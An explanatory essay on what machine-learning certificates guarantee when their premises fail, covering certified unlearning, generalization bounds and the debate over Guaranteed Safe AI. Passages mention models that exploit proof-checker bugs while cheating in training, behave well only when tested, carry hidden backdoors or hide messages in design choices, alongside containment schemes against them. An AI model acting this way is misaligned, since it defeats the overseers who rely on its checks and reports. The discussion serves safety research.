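# What a certificate is worth when its premises fail for deep networks

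## What a certificate claims and what it assumes

In machine learning, a certificate is a theorem applied to a particular model or procedure. It gives a number or property that holds if the theorem's premises hold. People use certificates to show that a model will make few errors on new data, that deleted training data has left no trace in the model, that small changes to an input cannot alter the model's answer, or that its behaviour meets a written specification. Certificates are attractive because they cover every case that satisfies the premises, not only the cases somebody tested. But many of the theorems are about simpler mathematical objects than the deep neural networks firms now deploy, which often violate the premises.

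Suppose a photo-sharing firm has trained a deep network on its customers' pictures, and a customer, Anna, asks the firm to delete hers. Retraining the network without her pictures would take weeks, so the firm runs a quick procedure that adjusts the network's parameters. It then writes to Anna that her data is "certified" gone, with a privacy figure of ε = 1. The proof behind this certificate assumes a convex loss, but the network's loss is not convex, so it is not obvious what the certificate guarantees her.

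The letter is invented, but firms could easily write one like it. NIST, the US standards institute, has issued guidelines for judging privacy guarantees, which use the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. As for the proof, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) introduced certified removal for linear models with convex losses in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, and wrote in their conclusion that removal from models with non-convex losses "is unsupported". Some newer methods don't require convexity, but *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026), which presents one, notes that recent methods typically rely on premises such as strong convexity.

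### The parts of a certificate

Anna's letter involves premises, a theorem, a computed number and the property she cares about. The premises are conditions on the loss, a function of the parameters that measures how badly the model fits its training data and that training reduces. In the linear case that Guo and colleagues treat, the loss must be convex, its gradient on any single example must stay within a known bound, and its curvature may change no faster than a known rate. Under these conditions, the theorem limits how much the quickly corrected model can differ statistically from a retrained one. The computed number is ε, with a companion δ. Anna cares that nobody who gets hold of the network can learn from it what her pictures showed.

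Mathematics covers only the step from the premises to the number. Checking that the premises describe the firm's network takes facts about the network, and deciding whether the number captures what Anna wants takes judgement. If her sister uploaded the same pictures, a network retrained without Anna's copies has still learned from them, and it could still reproduce her face even if the certificate is flawless.

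### The terms in which premises are stated

Most of the premises describe the shape of a function. A loss with a single parameter x is enough to show what each term means, though a real network has millions of parameters or more.

A function is *convex* if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, as with x². The function (x² − 1)² + 0.3x is not convex. It has a valley near x = −1 with its floor at about −0.3, a shallower valley near x = 1 with its floor at about 0.3, and a hump between them. A search that starts at x = 2 and moves only downhill, in small steps, stops in the shallower valley and never reaches the deeper one. This cannot happen with a convex function, because every local minimum is global.

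*Strong convexity* also requires the slope to rise by at least some fixed amount m for every unit of x. The slope of x² is 2x, so m is 2. The function x⁴ is convex but not strongly convex, because its slope hardly changes near zero. A strongly convex loss has a single minimum, and removing one example whose effect on the slope is limited can shift that minimum only a little. The deletion procedure therefore has a single target, the new minimum, which lies close to the old one.

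The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. For 3x it is 3, and for sin x it is 1. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line, because it keeps getting steeper, but between −5 and 5 its constant is 10. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* that earlier work on unlearning assumed a loss that was both Lipschitz and strongly convex, and that these conditions contradict each other unless the parameters stay within a limited region. For example, if the slope must stay between −10 and 10 and must rise by at least 2 per unit of x, then x can range over an interval at most 10 units long.

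A function is *smooth* if its slope has a finite Lipschitz constant, so the slope cannot jump. For x² that constant is 2. The function |x| is not smooth because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, although |x| itself has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The function max(0, x), which many networks use in their layers, has the same kind of kink.

The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes the curvature at a point. With one parameter it is a single number, which for x² is 2 everywhere. For the function with two valleys it is 12x² − 4, which is 8 at x = 1 and −4 at x = 0, where the graph bends downwards. A negative value anywhere rules out convexity, and strong convexity with constant m means the value never drops below m. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so people approximate it.

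### Reading ε and δ

An (ε, δ) guarantee compares two random procedures. In Anna's case, one trains on her pictures and then runs the quick deletion, and the other trains without them from the start. Because both involve chance, each could produce many different networks, some likelier than others. The guarantee is that for every set T of possible networks,

P(deletion gives a network in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retraining gives a network in T) + δ,

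and that the same holds with the two procedures swapped. The number δ is, roughly, the probability that the limit on the ratio fails. Guo and colleagues set it to 1 in 10,000 in their experiments. At δ = 1 the inequality holds for any two procedures whatever, since no probability exceeds 1.

The ratio e^ε grows quickly as ε increases. Suppose an attacker starts with even odds on whether Anna's pictures were in the training data, and then inspects the network. If δ is zero, the attacker's chance of guessing right is at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

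| ε | Largest ratio, e^ε | Attacker's best possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 7 | about 1,100 | 99.9% |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 99.995% |

If a retrained network would show some telltale feature with probability 1 in 1,000, then at ε = 0.1 the probability after deletion is at most about 1.1 in 1,000. At ε = 10 the computed limit is about 22, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

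It is therefore odd that practitioners accept values near 10. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide to differential privacy (the theory behind these guarantees), sorts values of ε into three tiers: up to 1 is strong, up to 10 is reasonable, and above 10 the guarantee alone is not sufficient evidence. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a later guide that applies some of the same standards, calls the guarantee on its own "vacuous" above 10. The middle tier reflects custom more than the definition, and the 2023 guide describes the goal of ε ≤ 10 as undocumented but widely used. The custom has some experimental support, since *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) cites work in which models with ε of 7 or more were still adequately defended against existing attacks. But a guarantee is meant to cover other attacks too, and those experiments did not test them.

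ε also does not translate directly into an amount of leakage. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) considers a survey in which each person gives a true answer with probability 75% and otherwise a random false one. For a yes-or-no question, this corresponds to ε = log 3, about 1.1. If people choose among 3,790 emoji instead, the same 75% corresponds to an ε of about 9.33. The second ε is larger because an observer does learn more in the emoji survey, having started with a 1 in 3,790 chance of guessing the answer. But a reader who saw only "9.33" would be unlikely to guess that a quarter of the answers are false. For a trained network, a large ε is only an upper limit on the leak. The actual amount is even harder to judge because, as Cyffers notes, it is very difficult to predict which set of outcomes has the largest ratio, or whether that set occurs often enough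 to leak anything in practice.

### Four defects

Certificates can fall short in quite different ways, which people tend to lump together under "the theory doesn't apply".

Sometimes a premise is false for the model in question. A hospital removes a patient's scans from a ten-layer network using a procedure whose proof requires a convex loss. The network's loss is not convex, so the theorem does not apply and the ε on the hospital's form is unproven. Other premises can fail too. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) analyses how a common family of deletion certificates fails when the deleted records are not a random sample of the data, and there is no reason to expect people who ask for deletion to be a random sample.

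A guessed constant is harder to spot. A carmaker might certify that changes of up to two grey levels cannot alter its sign reader's answer, using a Lipschitz constant of 1 that an engineer typed into a settings file. If the true constant is 40, the proof covers changes of only a twentieth of a grey level. Some Lipschitz constant may well exist, and the algebra may be correct, but the result depends on a value that nobody established. For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, Guo and colleagues could work out the constants by hand. With inputs of length at most 1, the gradient never exceeds 1 and the second derivative of the loss has a Lipschitz constant of 1/4. Zhang and colleagues found it intractable to compute a practical upper limit on the constants for deep networks. They treated the constants as adjustable settings, set both to 1, and acknowledged that the resulting certification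 level can be imprecise.

A certificate can also be sound but vacuous. Suppose a bank proves, from premises that all hold, that its fraud detector will misclassify at most 130% of new transactions. This bound adds no information, because no detector can misclassify more than 100%. The fault in such a case may lie with the analysis and not with the model. In *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024) encountered such a bound in earlier privacy research. It allowed for two models being as far apart as the permitted region of parameters lets them be, and when applied to unlearning, it could not show that unlearning takes less computation than retraining from scratch. They obtained a useful bound for the same algorithm by tracking how far apart the two models can drift during training.

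Finally, a sound and informative number may concern the wrong property. For example, a delivery firm might prove that no moderate change in brightness can alter what its drone's vision network reports, while its drones keep hitting overhead wires because the network misses them in every light. Guo and colleagues use a less obvious example, about deleting training data, to explain why their definition compares probabilities rather than distances. In their linear model, each training example has its own weight, which is zero unless the example was in the data. If a deletion procedure shrinks Anna's weight to 0.001, the model is very close to one retrained without her data. A proof of that closeness would be correct, but anyone who sees that the weight is not zero still knows that Anna was in the data.

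Anna's letter has the first defect and may have others. Which defects it has matters in practice. More computing power might replace a guessed constant with a valid one, and better mathematics might tighten a vacuous bound, but neither would help with the drones.

### An unproved conclusion may still be true

When a theorem's premise is false, its proof no longer applies, but its conclusion may still be true. For example, one theorem guarantees that a downhill search with suitably small steps on a smooth convex function approaches the lowest value, if the function has a minimum. The function with two valleys, (x² − 1)² + 0.3x, is not convex, so the theorem does not apply to it. The conclusion still holds for a search that starts at x = −2, which ends in the deeper valley, but fails for one that starts at x = 2, which ends in the shallower valley.

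A deletion claim can also be true when the proof offered for it fails. Guo and colleagues observe that retraining from scratch on the remaining data achieves ε = 0 by definition, whatever the shape of the loss. If the photo firm had retrained its network this way but attached the convex proof to its letter by mistake, Anna's data would be gone even though the proof was worthless.

To show that the conclusion is false, someone has to find a leak larger than the certificate allows. An audit is an attempt to break a claimed guarantee by experiment. For a privacy guarantee, it estimates how often certain outcomes occur with and without a given record, which gives a lower limit on the true ε. If an audit of Anna's network put that limit at 3, with adequate statistical confidence, it would refute the claim that ε = 1. A lower limit of 0.2 would not refute the claim, but it would not prove it either,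 because a better attack might raise the limit. So when a certificate's premise is false, its conclusion may still be true, but any evidence for it must come from elsewhere.

### Why a certificate might appear in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British regulators formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries with dangerous equipment adopted them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a common layout, with claims at the top, evidence at the bottom, and arguments that connect the two.

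A certificate would serve as evidence, most naturally for a claim too broad for testing to settle, such as that *no* small disturbance of a camera image will make a vehicle misread a stop sign. Regulators are interested in such evidence. *The research objectives and expected outcome*, a project description from the European aviation regulator EASA, lists topics for which the agency wants methods and tools to streamline approval, including guarantees on how well machine-learning models generalise.

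Evidence needs an argument to connect it to a claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for AI safety cases in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. It is easy to make the same omission with a certificate, because a theorem already looks like an argument. But the theorem does not show that its premises hold for this network, that someone has established its constants, or that its number concerns the hazard in question. How much confidence the whole safety case deserves depends largely on the argument for these three points.

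## Four views of what such a guarantee is worth

People who work on these guarantees disagree about what to do when the argument for a certificate's premises is weak. Some would demand a better proof, and others would set the theorem aside and rely on tests. Some value a bound for what it explains, even if its number is useless, and some would change the model or its training until the premises are true. Few people hold only one of these views. One of the sharpest critics of formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification, also says he quite likes it. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants proofs but also wants to replace deployed neural networks with programs that are easier to prove things about.

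### Proof first

The first argument for proof is that tests can miss faults. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that "red-teamers could fail to find serious failures" (red-teamers attack a system to expose its faults). OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release. A saboteur could give a model a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, and make it cryptographically hard to detect. Adversaries look for the inputs that testers overlooked, and they try something else when an attack fails.

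Conclusions drawn from even a long clean test record depend on assumptions. Suppose a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. Dalrymple and colleagues would infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only on roads like those in the test. If human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the inference may fail. A proof also depends on assumptions, but its author at least has to write them down.

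The paper proposes a family of methods called Guaranteed Safe AI, which combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For software that runs a power grid, the world model might describe how current flows when a line fails, and the specification might allow at most a 1% chance of a blackout in a year. The verifier would check a proof that the software stays within that limit.

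Such guarantees need not be absolute. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a defence of the proposal she co-authored, distinguishes proofs of different strengths. An engineer might prove that two subsystems never run at the same time, or that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C. A weaker proof shows only that an estimate would approach a valid limit if the computer ran for long enough, so nobody can fully trust its current estimate.

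Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This improvement is better evidence for theory than for proof, because bridge engineers work with approximate models and generous safety margins.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further and argue that proof is the only path that guarantees control of artificial general intelligence. However intelligent an AI is, they write, "it can't do what's provably impossible". Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A 300-line program can check any proof in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, so people could accept a proof from an AI they do not trust. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on these ideas, Tegmark (2023) explained that by "provable"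 he meant that the laws of physics make the harm impossible, not that the proof is good enough to persuade a judge.

A proof makes something impossible only within a formal model, and a real machine may still do it if the model leaves something out. For example, even if a programmer proves that a program never outputs a secret key, an eavesdropper might work out the key from variations in the chip's power use. *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), a newsletter sympathetic to the approach, calls this problem the "world-spec gap".

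### When proofs become cheap

In 2023, the labour of writing proofs was a large obstacle. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote of the "gargantuan effort" behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with formal proofs of its properties. AI has since taken over much of this work. Tegmark (2025), in a later talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI could prove existing programs correct in 96% of cases, up from 68% a year earlier. When AI had to write both the program and the proof from a human-written specification, it succeeded in 82% of cases in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes a verification project for the programming language Move that took 27 working days with AI, and estimates that it would have taken five to six months without AI.

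Progress of this kind has changed research plans at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA had planned to spend £18 million on specialised AI systems for its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched and Ammann now directs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he dropped this part because he expected general models to acquire many of the same abilities. The programme moved the money to tools for modelling and proof.

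When proofs are easy to produce, the premises become the bottleneck, at least for software, and the programme's leaders say much the same. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". A computer can check a million-line proof, but people still have to decide whether the theorem was the right one to prove. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), Dalrymple predicted that proofs about large systems will be incomprehensibly complex and will rest on assumptions that are "barely comprehensible" to the scientific community as a whole. He imagines many thousands of scientists, perhaps hundreds of thousands, auditing those assumptions with help from AI.

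AI can help with the premises too, for instance by finding cases where a specification permits something absurd. But Ammann would not let it write the world model unaided, because its mistakes or deceptions would then become premises. In some fields, proof is still hard. Ammann warns that it may not be feasible to find a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. One alternative is to have AI search for a quantity that can only fall as the grid settles, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If such a quantity exists, the grid is stable. Finding one is hard, but a small program can check that it has the required property.

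The guarantee also assumes that the program checking the proofs is sound. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, OpenAI has reported soundness bugs in the proof checker Lean, which could let it accept a proof of something false. It is unclear whether OpenAI's staff found all of them deliberately or a model stumbled on some while cheating in training. Developers can fix such bugs once they know of them, so they are easier to repair than a bad world model. But an AI with an incentive to pass the check might find the next bug before developers do.

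The original plan for Guaranteed Safe AI also had a political premise. Its proponents hoped for wide agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proofs. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely, and Dalrymple no longer thinks it feasible, mainly because of competition with China. The programme has turned first to cybersecurity, where proof has its best record. Some of the best evidence that such proofs are worth having comes from HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. Red teams mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, and verified components including seL4 held up.

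### Tests first

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. A researcher might simplify the problem by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers, but the proof would then be about a different network, and Hatfield-Dodds considers its conclusions irrelevant to the one that runs.

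Ammann largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds about large networks, but replies that Guaranteed Safe AI checks what they produce against a world model and does not try to prove anything about their parameters. Hatfield-Dodds objects to the world model too, saying "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather they spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

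Another critic, whom Ammann quotes, gives the example of Perseverance, the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had a guarantee that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. They had no guarantee that the landing would succeed, or even that a short circuit would not stop the software.

In reply, Ammann argues that a world model can be sound without being exact. A model that predicts a temperature of 43.7°C will almost always be slightly wrong, but one that predicts only "below 50°C" may always be right, and that may be enough for a safety proof. She applies the same idea to viruses. Scientists would have to simulate an entire body in impossible detail to predict how often a patient will cough. But she suggests they could show that a virus cannot infect anyone just by checking that none of its proteins can get it through the membrane of a human cell. She accepts that this test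 would also reject some harmless sequences, including useful gene therapies.

A cautious model is more likely to be true than an exact one, but someone still has to establish that it covers every dangerous case. If the virus model left out the sugars on the surface of cells, influenza might be classified as safe even though it attaches to them. Ammann would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a safer mode when they diverge. That would work for a power grid, where engineers can often intervene in time, but it would help little after the release of a virus.

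Commenting on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal "vaporware" and the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible", though he said he would love to see a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair, since the paper was less than a year old and funded projects would test its ideas. More than a year later, in July 2026, Dalrymple said that the programme's work on world models was still theory, with nothing yet to try. He expected useful tools by the end of 2027. Hatfield-Dodds's challenge therefore still stands for physical systems, although verified software has had real successes.

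Critics also dislike the word "guarantee", which may lead people to drop their other precautions. *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* changed its name from *Progress in GSAI* (Guaranteed Safe AI) partly because "guarantee" doesn't evoke "swiss cheese", a stack of imperfect defences whose holes do not line up. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. However, a guarantee that depends on a model gives people a good reason to monitor whether the model is right. People easily forget that condition, though. If Anna reads that her pictures are "certified" gone, she is unlikely to ask whether the loss was convex. Neither side offers measurements of how readers understand such words, so the danger of false confidence is plausible but unproven.

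The main difficulty for this view is that tests also depend on premises. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that any empirical evaluation assumes the test inputs are sufficiently similar to those the system will meet in use. An AI that recognises a test and behaves well only then would violate that assumption without anyone noticing. Omohundro, in a comment on Ammann's post, adds that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI will find the flaw. He has a point about software, where he and Tegmark note that security flaws keep turning up even in basic programs such as ssh, which people use to log in to remote computers. His claim is less clearly true of physical machinery, for which a proof is also harder to get.

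### Bounds as clues

A theorem can also be useful to people who do not rely on the number it gives. Deep networks with enough parameters to memorise random labels often still perform well on new data. Some traditional theories of generalization cannot explain this, because they penalise models that can fit noise. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that other theories, some of them decades old, explain it well: "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did".

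One of the bounds he uses depends on how far a trained network can be compressed. Suppose the compressed file takes up C bits, in a coding chosen beforehand, and there are n independent training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

With a million examples and δ = 0.05, the square root comes to the following.

| Compressed size, C | Percentage points added to the training error |
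|---|---|
| 32 million bits | 333 |
| 1 million bits | 59 |
| 100,000 bits | 19 |
| 10,000 bits | 6 |

An uncompressed network with a million 32-bit parameters is in the first row, and its bound is vacuous. If the network compresses to 10,000 bits, the bound becomes informative. The formula does not include the number of parameters, which helps explain why a huge network can generalize well if training leads it to a simple solution.

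Wilson also argues from the formula that developers should use a flexible model and bias it toward simple solutions. He illustrates this by fitting polynomials of order 2 and order 15 to three problems with varying amounts of data. He also fits an order-15 polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term, so that it uses the higher-order terms only when the data require them. The penalized polynomial did as well as or better than the other two on every problem and at every amount of data. This result does not depend on whether a tight bound could be computed for the curves.

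Wilson thinks bounds are more than clues, and he cites informative ones for models with billions of parameters. But the clue view would hold even if every bound were vacuous, so it assumes the least of the four. It is also the least useful for writing a safety case, because an explanation of why networks in general perform well puts no limit on how often a particular scanner misses a tumour.

A bound can also be a misleading clue to which network will make fewer errors. To compute it, a researcher must choose in advance which solutions to count as simple. Wilson notes that the bound holds for any such choice, but a choice that suits the network badly makes the bound loose. So if one network has a bound of 150% and another 200%, the second may still make fewer errors. A developer who picks the first network needs held-out data to check whether it was the right pick, and could have used that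 data to pick between them. The bound is more useful when the developer is still deciding what to build and has no model to test.

### Repair

Engineers can try to make a false premise true. For example, they can clip each example's gradient during training, which guarantees that its size stays within the limit a theorem assumes. They can then add noise to hide what remains of any one example's influence.

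Tegmark and Omohundro propose a more drastic repair. They expect that powerful AI systems with proofs of safety "will generally not be neural networks", whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Tegmark would use neural networks to discover algorithms and then have AI rewrite these as ordinary code with a proof. He says that if the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write a program and then verify it, rather than have him fly the rocket himself. Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the more of its knowledge it will be able to export this way. His talk gives no evidence for this conjecture, and the plan depends on it because any skill that cannot be exported stays in the network.

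Dalrymple would keep the neural network but restrict its output. He compares unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers can use if they build a strong enough container. Under his proposal, the AI would work only on problems with a single correct answer. Suppose it has to design a face mask with a given cost, weight and efficiency. If 1,024 designs are equally good, the AI can hide a ten-bit message in its choice among them. Dalrymple would therefore add perhaps 50 ranked tie-breakers, such as the smoothest shape or the most uniform curvature, until only one design is best, and require the AI to prove that its design is the best one. The AI can then only give the answer or withhold it, a choice that conveys at most one bit by Ammann's count.

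This would rule out much useful work. Dalrymple, who wants the method to succeed, guesses that tasks with such specifications generate about 5% to 12% of GDP. Ammann does not expect the method to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify what safety means. Omohundro is more hopeful, and argues that an AI restricted to formal problems and proofs could solve any problem people want solved. That seems unlikely if Dalrymple is right that most economic activity lacks such specifications.

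Hatfield-Dodds objects that competition would undermine the repair. He doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so somebody will still deploy the networks and society will still face their risks. A user can also easily turn a system that only answers questions into one that acts, by writing a short loop that repeatedly asks it what a robot should do next and sends the robot each answer.

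People sometimes repair a guarantee by narrowing it. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that DNA synthesis machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that each sequence is harmless to humans, which he said would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that they meant a proof that the machine will make only sequences on a permitted list, drawn up by, for example, a biosafety board. That is far more realistic to prove, but it would not show that the listed sequences are safe. Their safety would depend on the board's judgement, and a researcher with a new vaccine would have to wait for the board's approval.

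### Where the views part

Much of this dispute is about facts, and the answers may differ from one kind of certificate to another. One question is whether a tight bound is enough. Suppose a bank used Wilson's formula to prove that its fraud detector misclassifies at most 6% of new transactions. The number would be informative, but the proof assumes that next year's transactions will resemble last year's, and fraudsters change their methods. Another question is whether loose bounds rank models correctly. If networks with a bound of 200% usually make more errors than those with a bound of 150%, developers can learn something from the bounds even though they prove nothing. Otherwise, bounds are useful as clues only if they help explain how networks behave or how to design them.

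Anna's letter raises the question of how wrong a conclusion can be when its premise is false. On the firm's deep network, the true ε might be 1.3 instead of 1, or the network might still reproduce her pictures. If slightly false premises reliably led to slightly false conclusions, the firm could treat its certificate as an approximation. Otherwise, those who put tests first are right to ignore it. The firm could avoid the problem by repairing its procedure, but the repair might reduce accuracy or increase computing time. If these effects were large enough, the firm would do better to retrain the network without her pictures.

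The worth of a guarantee also depends on what testing can find. A few thousand trials will almost certainly reveal a fault that occurs once in a hundred uses but will probably miss one that occurs once in ten million, and attackers may think of something the testers did not. The photo firm might be content with a good audit. The case for a proof is stronger for an aircraft or a power grid, where even a very rare failure could kill people, but the premises are also harder to establish there.

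## Generalization bounds: from vacuous to informative numbers

Anna's certificate fails because one of its premises is false. Generalization bounds, which limit a model's error on new data, have mostly had a different problem with deep networks, which is that the limits are too high to be useful. The classical bounds need neither convexity nor a known Lipschitz constant. They assume only that the training examples are independent draws from the same source as the future data, so they apply to deep networks as well as to simple models. But *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) reports a bound of 3.8 × 10²¹ percent, computed from the weights of an ordinary image classifier. Another method gave a bound of 17.36% for the same classifier, whose measured test error was 5.84%.

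Part of this improvement is real, but researchers got many of the better numbers by certifying an altered version of the network, or by using held-out examples that could have given a tighter bound on their own.

### What it costs to choose a network

Suppose a postal service buys a finished digit reader and tries it on n independent images that played no part in its training. Each image is like the toss of a biased coin, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

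error on new data ≤ error on the n images + √[ln(1/δ) / 2n].

With 55,000 images and δ = 0.05, the square-root term adds about half a percentage point. This held-out bound applies regardless of the classifier's internal structure.

The formula does not work with the images that trained the reader, because training selects a network for doing well on exactly those images. Among a million networks, some will do well on them by luck. The classical remedy, uniform convergence, is to limit the gap between training error and true error for every network that training could have produced, all at once. The limit then covers whichever network training selects. In one standard version, for problems with two labels,

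error on new data ≤ training error + √[2 ln G(n) / n] + √[ln(1/δ) / 2n],

where G(n) is the largest number of different ways in which the family of networks can label n examples.

How fast G(n) grows depends on the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is 3, because a line can separate some sets of three points in every way but no set of four. If the VC dimension is 10 and there are 55,000 examples, the first square root adds about 6 percentage points. If the VC dimension is n or more, G(n) is 2ⁿ and the square root is √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18, so the bound is at least 118% even with no training errors.

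Deep networks are usually in this position. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, point out that a network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of parameters. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels each. A first layer of only 72 units therefore has 56,448 weights, more than the 55,000 images in the training set. For the networks they studied, the best known upper limits on the VC dimension ranged from 26 million to 187 million.

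More data would eventually tighten the bound. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, cite a bound in which the added term grows like depth × width / √n. If the unstated constant is 1, this term is about 2,200 percentage points for a network of depth 5 and width 1,024 trained on 55,000 images. Reducing it to 5 points would take about ten billion images.

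Rademacher complexity is a subtler measure that takes the images into account. To compute it, we label each training image +1 or −1 by coin toss and find the network in the family whose answers best match these labels. We multiply each answer by its label, average over the images, and then average over many sets of tosses and images. The result is near 0 for a family that can do little better than chance and 1 for a family that can match any labels. It replaces the first square root in the bound, so a family that can match any labels has a bound of at least 100%.

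### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and four colleagues tested real networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and on the much larger ImageNet. As Dziugaite and Roy summarise the results, standard training brought the training error to about zero, and the networks still did well on new images. When Zhang's team randomized the labels, the same training again brought the training error to about zero and took only a little longer.

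The problem extends beyond Rademacher complexity to any bound that adds to the training error a term calculated from the architecture, the images and n, without using the labels. If the labels of CIFAR-10 are random, nobody can predict a new one correctly more than 10% of the time, so a network trained on them has a true error of 90%. Its training error is zero, so the added term must be at least 90 percentage points for the bound to hold. The term is the same when the labels are correct, so the bound is also at least 90% for the network that generalizes well. A better proof can't lower it, because any smaller term would make the bound false for random labels.

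This argument does not apply to norm-based bounds. They depend on the size of the trained weights, or on how far training moved them from their starting values, and both quantities depend on the labels. Researchers hoped that a network would need larger weights to memorize noise than to learn a real pattern. But when Dziugaite and Roy applied the best available versions to networks trained in the ordinary way, the bounds were still vacuous.

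Nagarajan and Kolter found a more worrying fault. They trained a network of depth 5 on different amounts of MNIST data, updating it after every image. As the number of training images, n, grew, the test error fell roughly in proportion to n^−0.43, while the norm-based bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. At those rates, ten times as many images cut the error by about 63% and made the bounds almost five times as large. The bounds rose because the weights moved further from their starting values as the data increased. Although the effect was weaker with larger batches, a bound that rises while the test error falls leaves out something basic about why the network works.

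### PAC-Bayes bounds

Another approach, PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), penalizes a network only for how much training changed it. The developer chooses a probability distribution P over all parameter settings before seeing the data, and another distribution, Q, after training. The certificate covers a randomized network, which draws new parameters from Q for every image it classifies.

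The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q/P) over draws from Q. If training leaves the distribution unchanged, the penalty is zero. If Q is P restricted to a region that had probability one in a million under P, it is ln(1,000,000), or about 14.

The proof uses kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)], which measures the mismatch between a training error a and a true error b.

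1. For one fixed network, the training error is an average of n independent coin tosses, so a large mismatch is rare. Over random training sets, e^(n·kl) averages at most 2√n.
2. P does not depend on the data, so this limit survives averaging over networks drawn from P. A positive quantity seldom greatly exceeds its average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the P-average of e^(n·kl) is therefore at most 2√n/δ.
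3. For every Q, the Q-average of n·kl is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the P-average of e^(n·kl).
4. Since kl is convex and is at least 2(a − b)², it follows that

error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n].

The inequality holds for every Q at once, so the developer can choose Q after looking at the data. It does not include the number of parameters. The proof requires independent examples and a P that nobody adjusted to fit them. It requires nothing of the network's loss, since the only convexity it uses is that of kl.

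Dziugaite and Roy used this theorem to get what they believed were the first informative bounds for networks with more parameters than training examples. They trained networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They centred P on the random initial weights and Q on the trained weights, giving Q a separate variance for each weight. They then adjusted Q over 200,000 further steps to minimize the bound. Spreading Q out tends to reduce the divergence but makes the randomized network err more often, so the best Q balances these two effects.

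They did this for a network with 600 hidden units, once with true labels and once with random ones.

| | True labels | Random labels |
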